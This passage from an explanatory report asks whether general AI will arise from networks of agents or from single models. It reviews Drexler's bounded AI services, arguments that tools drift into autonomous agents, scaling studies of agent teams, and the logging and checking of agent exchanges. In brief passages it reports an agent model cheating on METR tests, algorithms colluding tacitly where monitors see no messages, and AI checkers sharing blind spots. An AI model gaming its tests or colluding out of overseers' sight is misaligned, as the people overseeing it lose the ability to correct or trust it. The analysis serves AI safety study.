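They also depend on training that earlier models lacked. Brown said that OpenAI had trained its older reasoning models to think alone, so messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. Now the company sometimes trains models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to reach goals together. He called this "a very difficult thing to train".

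Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) had predicted such a change. At the time, developers often wrote each agent's role into its prompt, so that one agent searched and another handled citations. Epoch AI expected these fixed roles to fade as models learned to divide up tasks themselves. If that continues, one model will be able to play any role in the group, including the orchestrator's.

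Copies of a model all have the same skills, and even their ability to cooperate comes from the model's own training, which supports the case that AGI appears first in a single model. Copies also tend to share weaknesses. METR found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Adding copies should help most with the remaining third, where the agent sometimes succeeded. It would do little for tasks that every copy fails, unless the group can break them into easier parts.

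But a group of copies isn't a single mind either. Each agent knows only what it has read, worked out or received from others. Two copies can try different approaches, reach different conclusions and need to persuade each other. If all the agents had shared one memory, they wouldn't have needed to send the 2.7 million messages.

Supporters of the patchwork scenario can therefore claim that the group, not any single agent, produced the proof, and that agents with identical training became useful to one another by doing different things. But they can't claim that the run combined specialists to reach general intelligence. The agents worked on mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and the run didn't test whether they could do the other things people do.

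Copies make one kind of safety testing easier, because developers who test the underlying model learn something about every copy at once, though not how thousands of copies will behave together.

### What happens if strong models become cheap

The economic case for patchwork AGI depends on buyers choosing cheap specialists over an expensive generalist. If a strong general model became almost as cheap, most of the demand for specialists might disappear.

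Prices are falling. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so the long report that cost $3 to produce with Fable 5 would now cost $2.40. Genewein and colleagues expect the work that today's models can do to become a commodity, with buyers switching easily between suppliers. Makers of specialists would then find it hard to charge much for them.

Tomašev and colleagues reply that specialists could remain slightly cheaper, but the saving also has to cover the cost of handing work to them. Suppose a specialist writes that report for half the price and saves $1.20. If one hand-over in a hundred fails and an employee spends $50 worth of time fixing it, failures cost an average of 50 cents per report, and the specialist is still worth using. If both models then become ten times cheaper, the specialist saves only 12 cents, while the employee's time costs as much as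 before. The specialist would then be worth using only if fewer than about one hand-over in 400 failed.

The reply is stronger for simple, high-volume jobs, where mistakes do little harm. Anthropic recommends its small Haiku 5.5 model for sorting and extraction at scale, Opus 5.5 for most work and Fable 5.2 for harder tasks. But these are all general-purpose models, so buyers who follow this advice create no demand for specialist models.

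The best models may also stay expensive. Genewein and colleagues note that more advanced AI might need much more computing power, and that rivals in fields such as cybersecurity will keep paying for the strongest system available. A company might use an expensive model for the hardest step and cheaper ones for the rest. Mixed groups would still be in demand, but their most general member would do the work the others couldn't.

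Cheap intelligence would not remove every reason to use several agents, because copies of the same model can have different tools, data and permissions. For example, the buyer and seller of a house might both use the same model. The buyer would tell one agent the most they would pay, and the seller would tell another the least they would accept. Neither would want a single agent to have both numbers, however intelligent or cheap it was.

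The same applies to competing companies that won't share their customer records, and to banks that require one party to make a payment and another to approve it. Demand for separately trained specialists could vanish while demand for separate agents kept growing. The agents in the resulting network would differ in what they could access and what they were authorized to do, but they could all be equally capable. If one of them was already an AGI, the single-model AGI would have come before the network.

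## The case that many limited agents are safer than one general system

Some people who expect intelligence to be spread across many systems think this makes the world safer. They see the main danger as one highly capable system with long-range goals of its own, and they argue that many limited systems could do the same work without anyone building such a system. The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, developed the idea at length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

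### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler calls his model Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. One of his examples is translation. A translation system might draw on more knowledge of physics, history and psychology than any human has, because that knowledge helps it choose the right words. But its task ends once it has translated the text, and it has no goals for what happens afterward.

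Each service has a set task, a time limit and a budget of computing power and other resources. A service can still be far better than people at its task, because the limits apply to the job and not to its intelligence. "Comprehensive" means that the services can together do anything an AGI could. If no existing service can do a job, other services develop a new one. A finished service doesn't need to be able to redesign itself, so developers can test it before release and expect it to stay the same afterwards.

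In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler compares this arrangement to the way institutions carry out large projects. Suppose a city wants a tram line. Several AI systems propose routes, and others look for flaws in them. The council chooses a route, and other systems each do one part of the work, such as ordering the rails, with a fixed budget and deadline. Others monitor the results so that the council can change the plan. Even planning, the most ambitious step, is a task with an end, as Drexler points out in *The Platform*, so a system can draft a thirty-year transport plan without having goals that last thirty years.

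### Why bounded tasks might not lead to a takeover

A common reason to fear a takeover is what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Whatever a system's final goal, it is usually more likely to succeed if it has more money, more computing power and protection from being switched off. Drexler accepts this for unlimited goals but not for limited tasks. A service translating a contract by noon gains nothing by acquiring a data centre. Greater intelligence doesn't change that, since Bostrom also holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, including a small one.

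A goal that sounds small can still have no limits. Drexler recalls Minsky's remark that a machine told to play the best possible chess might turn every resource it could reach into chess-playing machinery. An instruction to find the best move in one minute on one computer removes the incentive to acquire more resources, provided the machine stays within those limits.

Recent models don't always keep to such limits. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests, although the tasks had clear end points. In his later essay, Drexler counts such behaviour among the real risks that remain, but he regards it as a problem for engineers and regulators rather than a consequence of high capability. His argument therefore holds only if the surrounding software enforces the limits, because stating them in the prompt isn't enough.

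Drexler also expects competition to make services narrower, because developers who want an efficient translation system have no reason to pay for one that can also plan routes. So far, though, developers have often given one general model different prompts instead of building a new model for each job.

Drexler sees an "extraordinarily weak" case for assuming that a group of safe services would behave like a single powerful agent. There is no standard way to combine several agents' goals into one, and a client can set the agents against each other by asking one to criticise another's proposal. He does expect an economy of services to accumulate resources and improve its technology, as today's economy does, but without a single agent directing it.

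His caveats bring him closer to the people he disagrees with. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that advanced services would make dangerous agents easier to build. He is particularly worried about systems designed to make as much money as possible, and imagines one with internet access whose only objective is to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet that a share price will fall, then crash a power grid to make that happen. This system could use the same technology as the tram project, but would differ in the goal somebody chose for it and the limits they left out.

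### Whether competition turns services into agents

If customers prefer systems that act with more independence, developers may remove the limits one at a time. The writer Gwern makes this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only supplies information, and people decide what to do with it. An agent AI acts for itself, which saves the time people spend on checking and approving. If a person takes up a share h of the time needed for each decision, then even an infinitely fast AI can speed up the process by at most:

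maximum speed-up = 1 / h

If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, better software can at most double the system's speed. Removing the person lifts that limit. People may also stop improving the decisions. In "advanced chess", where humans and computers play as teams, the humans at first improved the computers' play. But from about 2007, according to Gwern, the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games.

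Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because agents can choose what to learn from. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo began by predicting the moves of human players, but it became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that weren't in the human games. Gwern concedes that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but thinks there will always be pressure to adopt them.

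Much of this is compatible with CAIS, since Drexler's services can take actions such as driving a car, and developers can train them by trial and error. He wants to avoid agents with open-ended goals, and the need for speed doesn't by itself create one. He expects AI to make tactical decisions in areas such as missile defence and fast trading, where a human would be too slow. For strategic decisions, a system that can make an excellent choice can also offer several excellent options, and a person can pick one. A board that meets four times a year to set a company's direction doesn't slow down the thousands of decisions made in between.

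In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that people will keep even the strategic decisions, because a company has no reason to employ a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice. The company might then combine its narrow systems into one that makes all the decisions, with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. The two therefore differ mainly on whether owners would give up control. Owners may find it hard to refuse if they believe that competitors have already done so.

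Ngo also sees a danger in the system that coordinates the services. To combine them for unfamiliar jobs, this overseer would need to understand the world broadly and carry out complicated plans over long periods. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the overseer into limited services too, but doubts that the result could compete. For example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and constantly revise it while writing his comments, and he can't see how separate services could share that work.

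He sums up the problem as a dilemma in which powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Longer tasks make the dilemma worse, because a service with a month and a million dollars is still bounded but has far more opportunity to acquire resources than one with a minute and a cent. As models become able to handle longer jobs, their owners will have reasons to give them longer deadlines and larger budgets.

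Ngo agrees with part of Drexler's case. In 2019 he thought it plausible that AI services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. He also thought a superintelligence made of services was much less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent. He disagreed partly about where researchers should focus. For example, cutting a 50% risk by a tenth lowers the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths lowers it by 4.5. Ngo considers unified agents more likely to cause a catastrophe, so he thinks they deserve more work unless the risks from services are much easier to reduce.

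### Exchanges between agents are easier to inspect than a model's reasoning

Tomašev and colleagues have a different reason for hope, which doesn't require every agent to have a bounded goal. When a single model prepares a financial report, most of the work happens in internal calculations that people can't easily interpret. When four agents prepare the report, they have to send one another requests and results. An overseer can record each exchange, charge for it or block it, much as a regulator oversees a market. If the agent that extracts revenue figures requests the staff's medical records, a gateway can block the request, and the log will show which agent sent it.

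The contrast is less sharp than it first appears. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and Tomašev and colleagues see monitoring that text as a chance to catch bad behaviour early. A log of agents' messages also misses anything they can achieve without communicating. The paper cites economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high by observing the market. Such agents never agree to fix prices, so an inspector who read all their messages would find no evidence of an agreement. Each agent is also opaque on its own, so Tomašev and colleagues want each one to pass safety tests before entering the market.

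The same paper can support both the hope and the warning about a runaway collective because it describes two kinds of network. The hope depends on a designed market, where every agent has a known owner and overseers can see and restrict trade. The warning is about a network that grows as companies connect their agents for their own reasons, and that might become generally intelligent without anyone noticing at first. If each company logs only its own agents, nobody sees a plan that runs through ten companies. Dividing intelligence among many agents creates an opportunity for oversight, but somebody still has to build the records and controls.

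### Plural AI

Ramez Naam worries more about who controls AI than about how its parts fit together. In *Plural AI*, an interview published in November 2026, he calls concentration of power the greatest risk and argues for giving as many people as possible access to capable AI. He thinks competition between several companies with closed models is already much safer than a single dominant laboratory, and that models anyone can download add further protection. He also wants AIs from different developers to check one another.

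Naam contrasts this with a "singleton", one extremely powerful AI that keeps the world safe. He writes in *Two AI Futures to Choose From* that this future depends on the most trustworthy people being the first to build such a system. If they make a mistake or turn out to be untrustworthy, nobody else has the power to correct them. Naam was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and grew up hearing family stories about how its government lied. He compares AI to the printing press, which Pope Alexander VI wanted to control in 1501, and rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons.

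Naam uses cybersecurity as an example. If only a few organisations have the best AI, everyone else has to wait for them to find and fix flaws. With broad access, a hospital or a small business can use AI to secure its own systems. But attackers can use the same models, and they often adapt faster. Naam expects intrusions to get worse in the near term but thinks defenders have the advantage in the long run. His case depends partly on how much damage attackers can do before defenders catch up.

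When the interviewers asked Naam what evidence would change his preference, he said he would have to believe that a single model could, on its own, create a real risk of human extinction. The patchwork scenario could come true without meeting that condition, because the danger there comes from a group whose members might each be harmless alone. Naam fears the same outcome as Tomašev and colleagues, in which one actor becomes too powerful for the others to restrain, but they differ on how well competition prevents it. Naam relies on rivals to keep one another in check, while Tomašev and colleagues warn in their DeepMind paper that one group of agents could beat its rivals and end the competition.

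### When the checkers share a fault

Checks between AIs work only if one system notices what another has missed. Suppose three AI reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous plans. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same plan only 0.1% of the time. If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 10%. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot they all share, at least 5% of dangerous plans will get through, even with a thousand such reviewers.

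Copies of one model share many failures, as METR's tests of GPT-5 agents showed. Tomašev and colleagues list the use of copies as an advantage for a collective, because copies are less likely to have conflicting aims. But their similarity would also make them worse at catching one another's errors. The paper's own layers of defence likewise provide strong protection only if they tend to fail in different circumstances.

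Drexler writes that diversity among AI systems is "essential to providing independent checks", and he lists similarity among the conditions that make it easier for AIs to collude. He proposes giving them different training, information and jobs, letting them keep no memory between jobs, and using several critics, any one of which can expose a deception. Some of these measures work even when the agents are copies of one model, because a copy that has to find the flaws in a plan will look for different things from the copy that wrote it. But it still can't find a flaw that the model is unable to recognise.

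Economic incentives may make AI systems less diverse. Drexler himself expects developers to pool what their systems learn, as makers of self-driving cars do. When one car meets a new hazard, the company can update the whole fleet, which is much cheaper than teaching each car separately. But the cars then also share any faults the company hasn't found.

Naam's answer is to have many developers, so that a fault in one company's model needn't appear in another's. That helps to the extent that the models fail in different cases, which separate ownership doesn't guarantee. He also argues that customers can switch between AI models at almost no cost, so no company can lock them in. But easy switching would also let most customers move to the same leading model, and a market with ten suppliers could end up running largely on one. A customer who wanted an independent check would have to insist that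 the reviewer use a different model, even if it was slightly worse.

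## Whether groups of agents can do what their members cannot

Drexler and the DeepMind researchers worry about different dangers, but both assume that a network of limited agents can do things that no member can do alone. Researchers have begun to test this by giving teams and single agents the same tasks. The comparison is fair only if both get the same total computing power. If ten agents each work for an hour, the single agent should get ten hours, or ten separate one-hour attempts.

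A team of agents can outperform a single agent by being faster, being more reliable, or doing something none of its members could do alone. Only the third directly supports the patchwork AGI hypothesis, because a faster or more reliable team is doing what one member could have done with more time or more attempts.

### How to tell the gains apart

*RoboTeam* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on controlling groups of robot arms, either as a single agent or in one of three kinds of team. With enough time, each of the four systems completed between 27 and 29 tasks. With a limit of six hours per task, the teams each completed 22 or 23 and the single agent completed 14. Most of this difference was due to speed, although the six-hour results alone might suggest that the teams had abilities the single agent lacked. The teams also used more tokens, because more agents had to read.

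*Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) reports that a team of agents was more reliable than a single agent on a robot-planning task. The team met the required standard in 39 of 40 runs and the single agent in 32, although the typical run took about as long for both. Three agents working separately met it in only 31 runs, even when the researchers kept the best of the three results, so the team's advantage came from working together and not just from having three tries. The team cost 23 cents a run, and the single agent cost 16 cents.

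A new ability is harder to demonstrate. If an agent has a probability p of completing a task, the chance that at least one of k separate attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent with a 5% chance of completing a task will probably fail the first few times, but it has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. A team that completes the same task 90% of the time is more reliable, but it isn't doing anything its members can't. To show that a team has a new ability, researchers need a task that a single agent still fails after many attempts or a very long time.

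### Evidence that teams add little

The best-known evidence for scepticism comes from Google. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) compares 180 configurations of GPT, Gemini and Claude models. These covered five designs: a single agent, separate agents whose answers were merged at the end, teams under an orchestrator, teams of equals and a mixture of the last two. Every system had the same prompts, tools and token budget, according to The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds*.

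On financial analysis, teams with an orchestrator scored 80.9% higher than a single agent, enough to raise a score of 35 to 63. The work divides easily, since one agent can study revenue while another studies costs. The task also resembles the financial report in the DeepMind paper. But a single agent could already do some of these tasks, so the higher average doesn't show that the teams gained a new ability.

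Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent at planning in Minecraft. Each item an agent crafts uses up materials and changes what it can make next. When several agents shared the planning, none had all the information, and they used part of their token budget to message each other. The Decoder reports that, across the study, single agents completed about three times as many tasks per token as teams with an orchestrator.

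Groups can also amplify their members' mistakes. Kim and Liu found that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked separately, because nobody checked their work before combining the answers. An orchestrator reduced the factor to 4.4.

Once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks, adding more agents usually helped little or made results worse. The journal version of the study is titled *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026). *TeamBench* (2026) also reports that teams improve results where single agents struggle and worsen them where single agents do well. If this pattern holds, teams will be worth using on fewer tasks as models improve.

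*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic, all running on the same small model with 7 billion parameters. An automatic search improved the prompts for the team and for the single agent, with the same limit on total model calls for each. The team then completed 103 of 134 tasks in a simulated household, and the single agent completed 101. The team succeeded on nine tasks that the single agent failed, and the single agent on seven that the team failed, so the difference could easily be chance. The search left the planner's and critic's prompts blank, and neither role had much effect on what the executor did.

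Another problem is that agents tend to agree with one another. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, name their law after Max Ringelmann, who found that people pulling a load together each pull less hard than they do alone. They estimate a group's effective size, meaning the number of fully independent agents that would provide as much evidence as the group does:

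effective size = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

The effective size of a group of N agents is the number of independent agents it counts as. It depends on c, which measures how much the agents' answers overlap, and β, which measures how quickly that overlap shrinks as the group grows. If β is zero, the effective size can't exceed 1/c. When agents debated hard multiple-choice questions, c was 0.85 and β was about zero, so 30 agents counted as about 1.2 independent ones. On difficult arithmetic problems, c was 0.57 and 30 agents counted as 1.7.

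The two researchers also showed some agents irrelevant answers from other questions instead of the other agents' answers. On the arithmetic problems, those agents gained about as much as agents that reread their own work. Much of the apparent benefit of debate may therefore come from a second look.

Only teams that mixed different models escaped the ceiling on effective size. That is encouraging for the patchwork hypothesis, which is about complementary specialists.

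Adding agents to a discussion can even reduce accuracy. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, put between one and eight copies of a model into a group chat. As copies were added, the larger models' accuracy typically rose and then fell, while the small models' accuracy did not improve. Reasoning suffered more than factual recall, because an irrelevant or mistaken message could disrupt a chain of logic.

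A team may also fail to use its best member. Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) describes research from Emory and Stanford in which teams did worse than their most capable agent, even when the researchers told them which one it was. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's opinion and everyone else's, and the problem grew with team size.

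Most of this evidence comes from models not trained to work together. Google's researchers changed how the agents were organised but not the models themselves. Dylan and colleagues used a frozen model, and Bertalanič and Fortuna mostly used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. These results show that putting existing models in a team often fails, but they don't show how well a model trained for teamwork would do.

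### Evidence that teams can do more

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) has the best candidate so far for an ability that a group has and its members lack. The researchers, at UC Berkeley and Microsoft Research, tested teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 copies on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions. The agents had no orchestrator and no assigned roles. They posted discoveries and failures in a shared folder, and adopted another agent's approach only when it had clearly done better.

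A single agent failed the game LP85 in all 64 trials, while teams of five solved it in 65% of theirs. Five agents working without communicating would each need about a 19% chance of success to match that rate. An agent with that chance would have only about a 1 in 700,000 probability of failing all 64 trials, so luck is a very poor explanation for the difference.

Teams of five agents won 8% of their trials across all 25 games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five separate agents. All the teams' wins came from four games. Matching the teams' win rate took 33 separate agents, which together used 4.9 times as many tokens as a team.

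Yet LP85 doesn't quite pass the strict test. Each agent could make only a limited number of moves per level, so a team of five had five times as many moves as one agent and could pool what its members learned. Park and colleagues compared the teams with agents working separately, each with the same limit as a team member. A single agent with five times as many moves might also have solved the game. Park and colleagues add that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on the benchmark, so the team soon became unnecessary.

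In a second, much longer experiment, four GPT-5.6 Sol agents spent 96 hours trying to make the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. Their program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best agent working alone and 2,461 for the best known human solution. In this case the agents could measure every improvement, and they combined one another's ideas, including ideas from failed attempts.

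Park and colleagues think communication helps because of this kind of checking. When one agent gets past a level or saves a few bytes, the others can confirm the result and build on it. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where feedback is a less reliable sign of progress, pairs of agents did no better than two separate attempts. Separate agents also did better when budgets were small, because a team has to use tokens on coordination before it sees any benefit.

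Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, come closer to a strict comparison. They gave Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, 12 long tasks such as speeding up code and writing formal proofs. On one of them, a machine-learning problem, doubling a single agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working together for 6 hours, which is the same number of agent-hours, scored about 5 points more.

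With 100 agents, the best arrangement was usually ten separate teams of ten. The best of those teams beat the best of 100 agents working alone on 10 of the 12 tasks. On a difficult mathematical formalisation, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100, while the best agent working alone scored 19.0. A single team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where the researchers tried it.

They explain this with a simple formula. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of n attempts scores about:

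μ + σ × aₙ

Here aₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve, about 2.5 for 100 draws and 1.5 for ten. On the machine-learning problem, single agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 agents should score about 82. Teams of ten had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. Working together raises the mean, and several teams have more chances at an unusually high score than one huge team does.

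Good organisation can raise the limit on useful team size. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built ScaleMAS, a system in which agents publish findings to a shared database and search it as needed. Each search returns only a few results, so an agent doesn't have to read more as the group grows. Findings that other agents have built on rank higher.

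With ScaleMAS, going from one agent to sixteen raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score from 38.1% to 65.3% on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of searching through web documents. Sixteen agents use more computing power than one, so that comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from teamwork. But ScaleMAS also beat agents that didn't communicate when both used about the same number of tokens. With the stronger Claude 5 Sonnet, eight ScaleMAS agents scored 79.8%, while four separate agents with a similar token budget scored 72.0%.

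Other comparisons at equal cost are less favourable to teams. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026), agents wrote programs to play video games. A team of four that exchanged code and criticism made 59.8% of the possible progress on average, while the best of four independent agents made 65.2%. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), a team running on Claude Opus 5.5 sped up a piece of chip software by a factor of 2.13 for $300, and a single agent with the same budget sped it up by a factor of 1.65. On another task, the two performed almost equally after each had spent $200.

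### A model trained for teamwork

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically to work in organisations. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others, which communicate on a message board. During training, every agent received the same reward for the group's result. A time limit encouraged them to work in parallel.

With eight hires, the trained model beat its own single-agent score on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and its average score across all 16 rose by 3.6 percentage points. Two other models, which lacked this training, had lower scores on 12 of the 16 when put into the same organisation. Discouraging results from models without such training may therefore underestimate what teams will be able to do.

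For this model, most of the improvement still came from extra computing power. When the researchers let a single agent think for as many tokens as the organisation used, it achieved about four-fifths of the organisation's gain over one agent working normally. However, they estimated that the organisation would reach a similar score in about a third of the time.

### What more agents buy

Ord's rough rule is that N agents work N^λ times as fast as one, with λ between 0.5 and 0.7. Understanding AI notes that this range is close to what economists find for human teams.

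| Agents | Speed if λ = 0.5 | Speed if λ = 0.7 | Time for a job that takes one agent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times | 5 times | 73 to 115 days |
| 100 | 10 times | 25 times | 15 to 37 days |
| 10,000 | 100 times | about 630 times | 14 hours to 4 days |

Larger groups use more agent-hours to do the same job. With λ at 0.5, a group of 10,000 finishes 100 times sooner than one agent but uses 100 times as many agent-hours. With λ at 0.7, it uses about 16 times as many. The formula applies only to jobs that one agent could eventually finish, so it can't be used to predict whether a group would solve a problem that its members never could.

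Naam argues that gains of that kind flatten much faster. With an exponent of 0.5, doubling the output takes four times as many agents. On a logarithmic curve, every tenfold increase in agents adds the same number of points, and on a still flatter curve, each tenfold increase adds fewer points than the one before. He thinks the clearest evidence from large teams fits either the logarithmic curve or the flatter one. Ord and Naam can both be right, because Ord measures how soon a group finishes and Naam measures how hard a problem it can solve.

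Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 support both of them. According to Understanding AI, going from one agent to ten produced most of the improvement. After two hours, 100 agents were far ahead of 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

The largest published experiment of this kind also found smaller gains from each doubling as groups grew. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents six hours to rebuild the document converter pandoc without seeing its code. A single agent's version passed 33.9% of the tests, compared with 50.9% for 128 agents and 55.1% for 1,024. Each doubling added about 2.4 percentage points on average up to 128 agents and about 1.4 after that. The larger groups had far more computing power, and nobody gave a single agent 1,024 times as long, so the larger groups may have scored higher partly because they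 worked faster.

Whether adding agents helps also depends on the kind of work. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, a lead agent divided similar rebuilding jobs among other agents. Adding agents to investigate the original program kept helping up to 16, the largest number tried, because each one tested different features, according to @IT's *GPT、Claude、Gemini「理想の上司」は？* (2026). Adding agents to write or check the code stopped helping after four, because the extra agents only received smaller pieces of the same plan.

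Speed can still lead to greater ability in the long run. Understanding AI gives the example of AI research, where a group that runs experiments faster may help produce a better model, even though the group itself doesn't become more intelligent. Brown doesn't expect groups of agents to make AI research 100 times faster any time soon, though he hasn't ruled out a threefold speedup.

### Why the studies disagree

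Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare a team with. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six resources that a fair comparison should track: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, separate attempts, and calls to outside tools. A team deserves credit for beating another system only if that system used at least as much of the resources being compared. If the other system does equally well without using more, the team has no advantage.

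In one of the studies in *PACE*, a single model answered 67.0% of questions correctly on average. Five copies that debated got 71.5%, which is 4.5 percentage points higher, but taking the majority answer from five copies that answered separately got 74.7%. Those separate answers were also the first round of the debate, so the rest of the debate used extra computation and made the result worse.

A debate can use far more computing power than the number of agents suggests. Five agents that debate for two rounds write ten answers, but each agent also reads the other four agents' answers from the first round. If an answer is as long as the question, the debate uses as many tokens as 20 separate answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined 123 cases from earlier studies in which a team had beaten a single quick answer. In 53 of them, the team's advantage disappeared or reversed when it was compared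 with repeated sampling instead.

A team's advantage over a single agent also depends on the instructions they receive. In Cohere's tests, a team scored 61.8% and a single agent 52.1%, according to @IT. When both received a more detailed procedure, the gap shrank from 9.7 points to 5.4. The teams cost four to seven times as much as a single agent.

What a group can do also depends on what its members know. If they all have the same information and can't consult anything else, talking may help them think but can't give them new evidence. If they have different information, they may be able to answer a question together that none of them could answer alone. Suppose three agents each hold a card marked 0 or 1 at random, and the question is whether the total is odd. One agent can only guess, and so can two who compare cards, but all three together can work out the answer.

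However, a group of agents can fail even when its members have all the necessary information between them. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence for a four-way choice among agents, they did worse after debating than they would have by guessing. The agents had to mention the right facts, notice that those facts mattered and put them together.

These distinctions explain much of the conflict. Bertalanič and Fortuna's debaters all saw the same question and couldn't look anything up. The agents in ScaleMAS searched different documents, and those in the ARC-AGI-3 games tried different moves, so they had information to share. The agents in the games could also see from the levels which discoveries worked.

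*PACE* also suggests why discussion helps weak agents more than strong ones. Suppose each round of discussion corrects 30% of the wrong answers and spoils 10% of the right ones. After one round, a group that starts with 60% right rises to 66%, while a group that starts with 90% right falls to 84%. The break-even point is 75%. A reliable way to check answers would raise that point, because agents would give up fewer correct answers.

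Unequal token budgets can't fully explain why teams and single agents perform differently. Google gave both the same number of tokens, and the teams still did much better on finance tasks and much worse on Minecraft planning. Some work is easier to divide among agents than other work, and a general system would have to do both kinds well.

### The case nobody has tested

No published comparison has tested a large, open network of different specialists across many fields, which is what the patchwork hypothesis describes. The biggest groups in these studies were copies of one model. Avalon-M1's specialists also run on one model and differ only in their instructions, tools and experience. Bertalanič and Fortuna mixed models, but used at most 30 small general-purpose ones and tested them on exam questions.

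Some further evidence favours variety. Researchers at NTT Research and Harvard found that teams of models with complementary strengths did better than teams built from a single model, as destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* reports. They also found that groups can become too large and split into camps that interpret the same evidence differently.

In every experiment described here, researchers chose the agents and gave them a common task. Members of an open network would have to find their own partners and also face work that no program can score. The strongest results for teams so far come mainly from proofs, games and code, where agents can check their progress.

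A direct test would be to give a network of agents and the best single model the same budget for a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, and look for tasks that only the network could complete. The single model would have to be at least as good as the network's strongest member. Otherwise the network could win by sending all the work to that member.

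## Whether a group of agents would act as one

In the experiments on teams, researchers set the agents' goal. The runaway collective that Tomašev and colleagues warn about would need its members to work together towards goals that nobody had given it. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group of people is an agent if it has views and aims of its own and acts on them. A company can meet that test, but traders in a market don't form an agent just by dealing with one another.

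### How a group can disagree with its members

A group's views might seem to be nothing more than its members' views added together. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, show why adding them together can fail. Suppose three members vote on whether p is true, whether q is true, and whether both are true:

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
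| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every member's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q".

In one of List and Pettit's examples, the members are judges in a contract case. Here p means there was a valid contract, and q means the defendant's behaviour would breach such a contract. The defendant is liable only if both are true. If the judges vote directly on liability, the defendant wins by two votes to one. If they vote on p and q and then apply the law to the results, the defendant loses, although no judge has changed their mind.

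A group can even choose something that all its members oppose. Suppose three workers who own a company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise and buy a safety device instead. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker thinks a different one of these conditions is not met, so all three oppose the purchase. But if they vote on each condition separately, each passes by two votes to one, and the group buys the device.

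List and Pettit prove that no voting rule can fully solve this problem. Any rule that accepts every combination of consistent opinions, counts all members equally and treats all questions alike will sometimes leave the group with incomplete or inconsistent views. Real groups manage by giving something up. They may put one person in charge, vote on certain questions first and derive the other answers from them, talk until most members agree, or leave some questions open. If the group in the table accepted an answer only when more than two-thirds of its members supported it, it would never contradict itself, but it would leave all three questions undecided.

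Groups of AI agents can use the same solutions. An orchestrator can make the final decision, and copies of one model may rarely disagree.

### Predicting a group from its members

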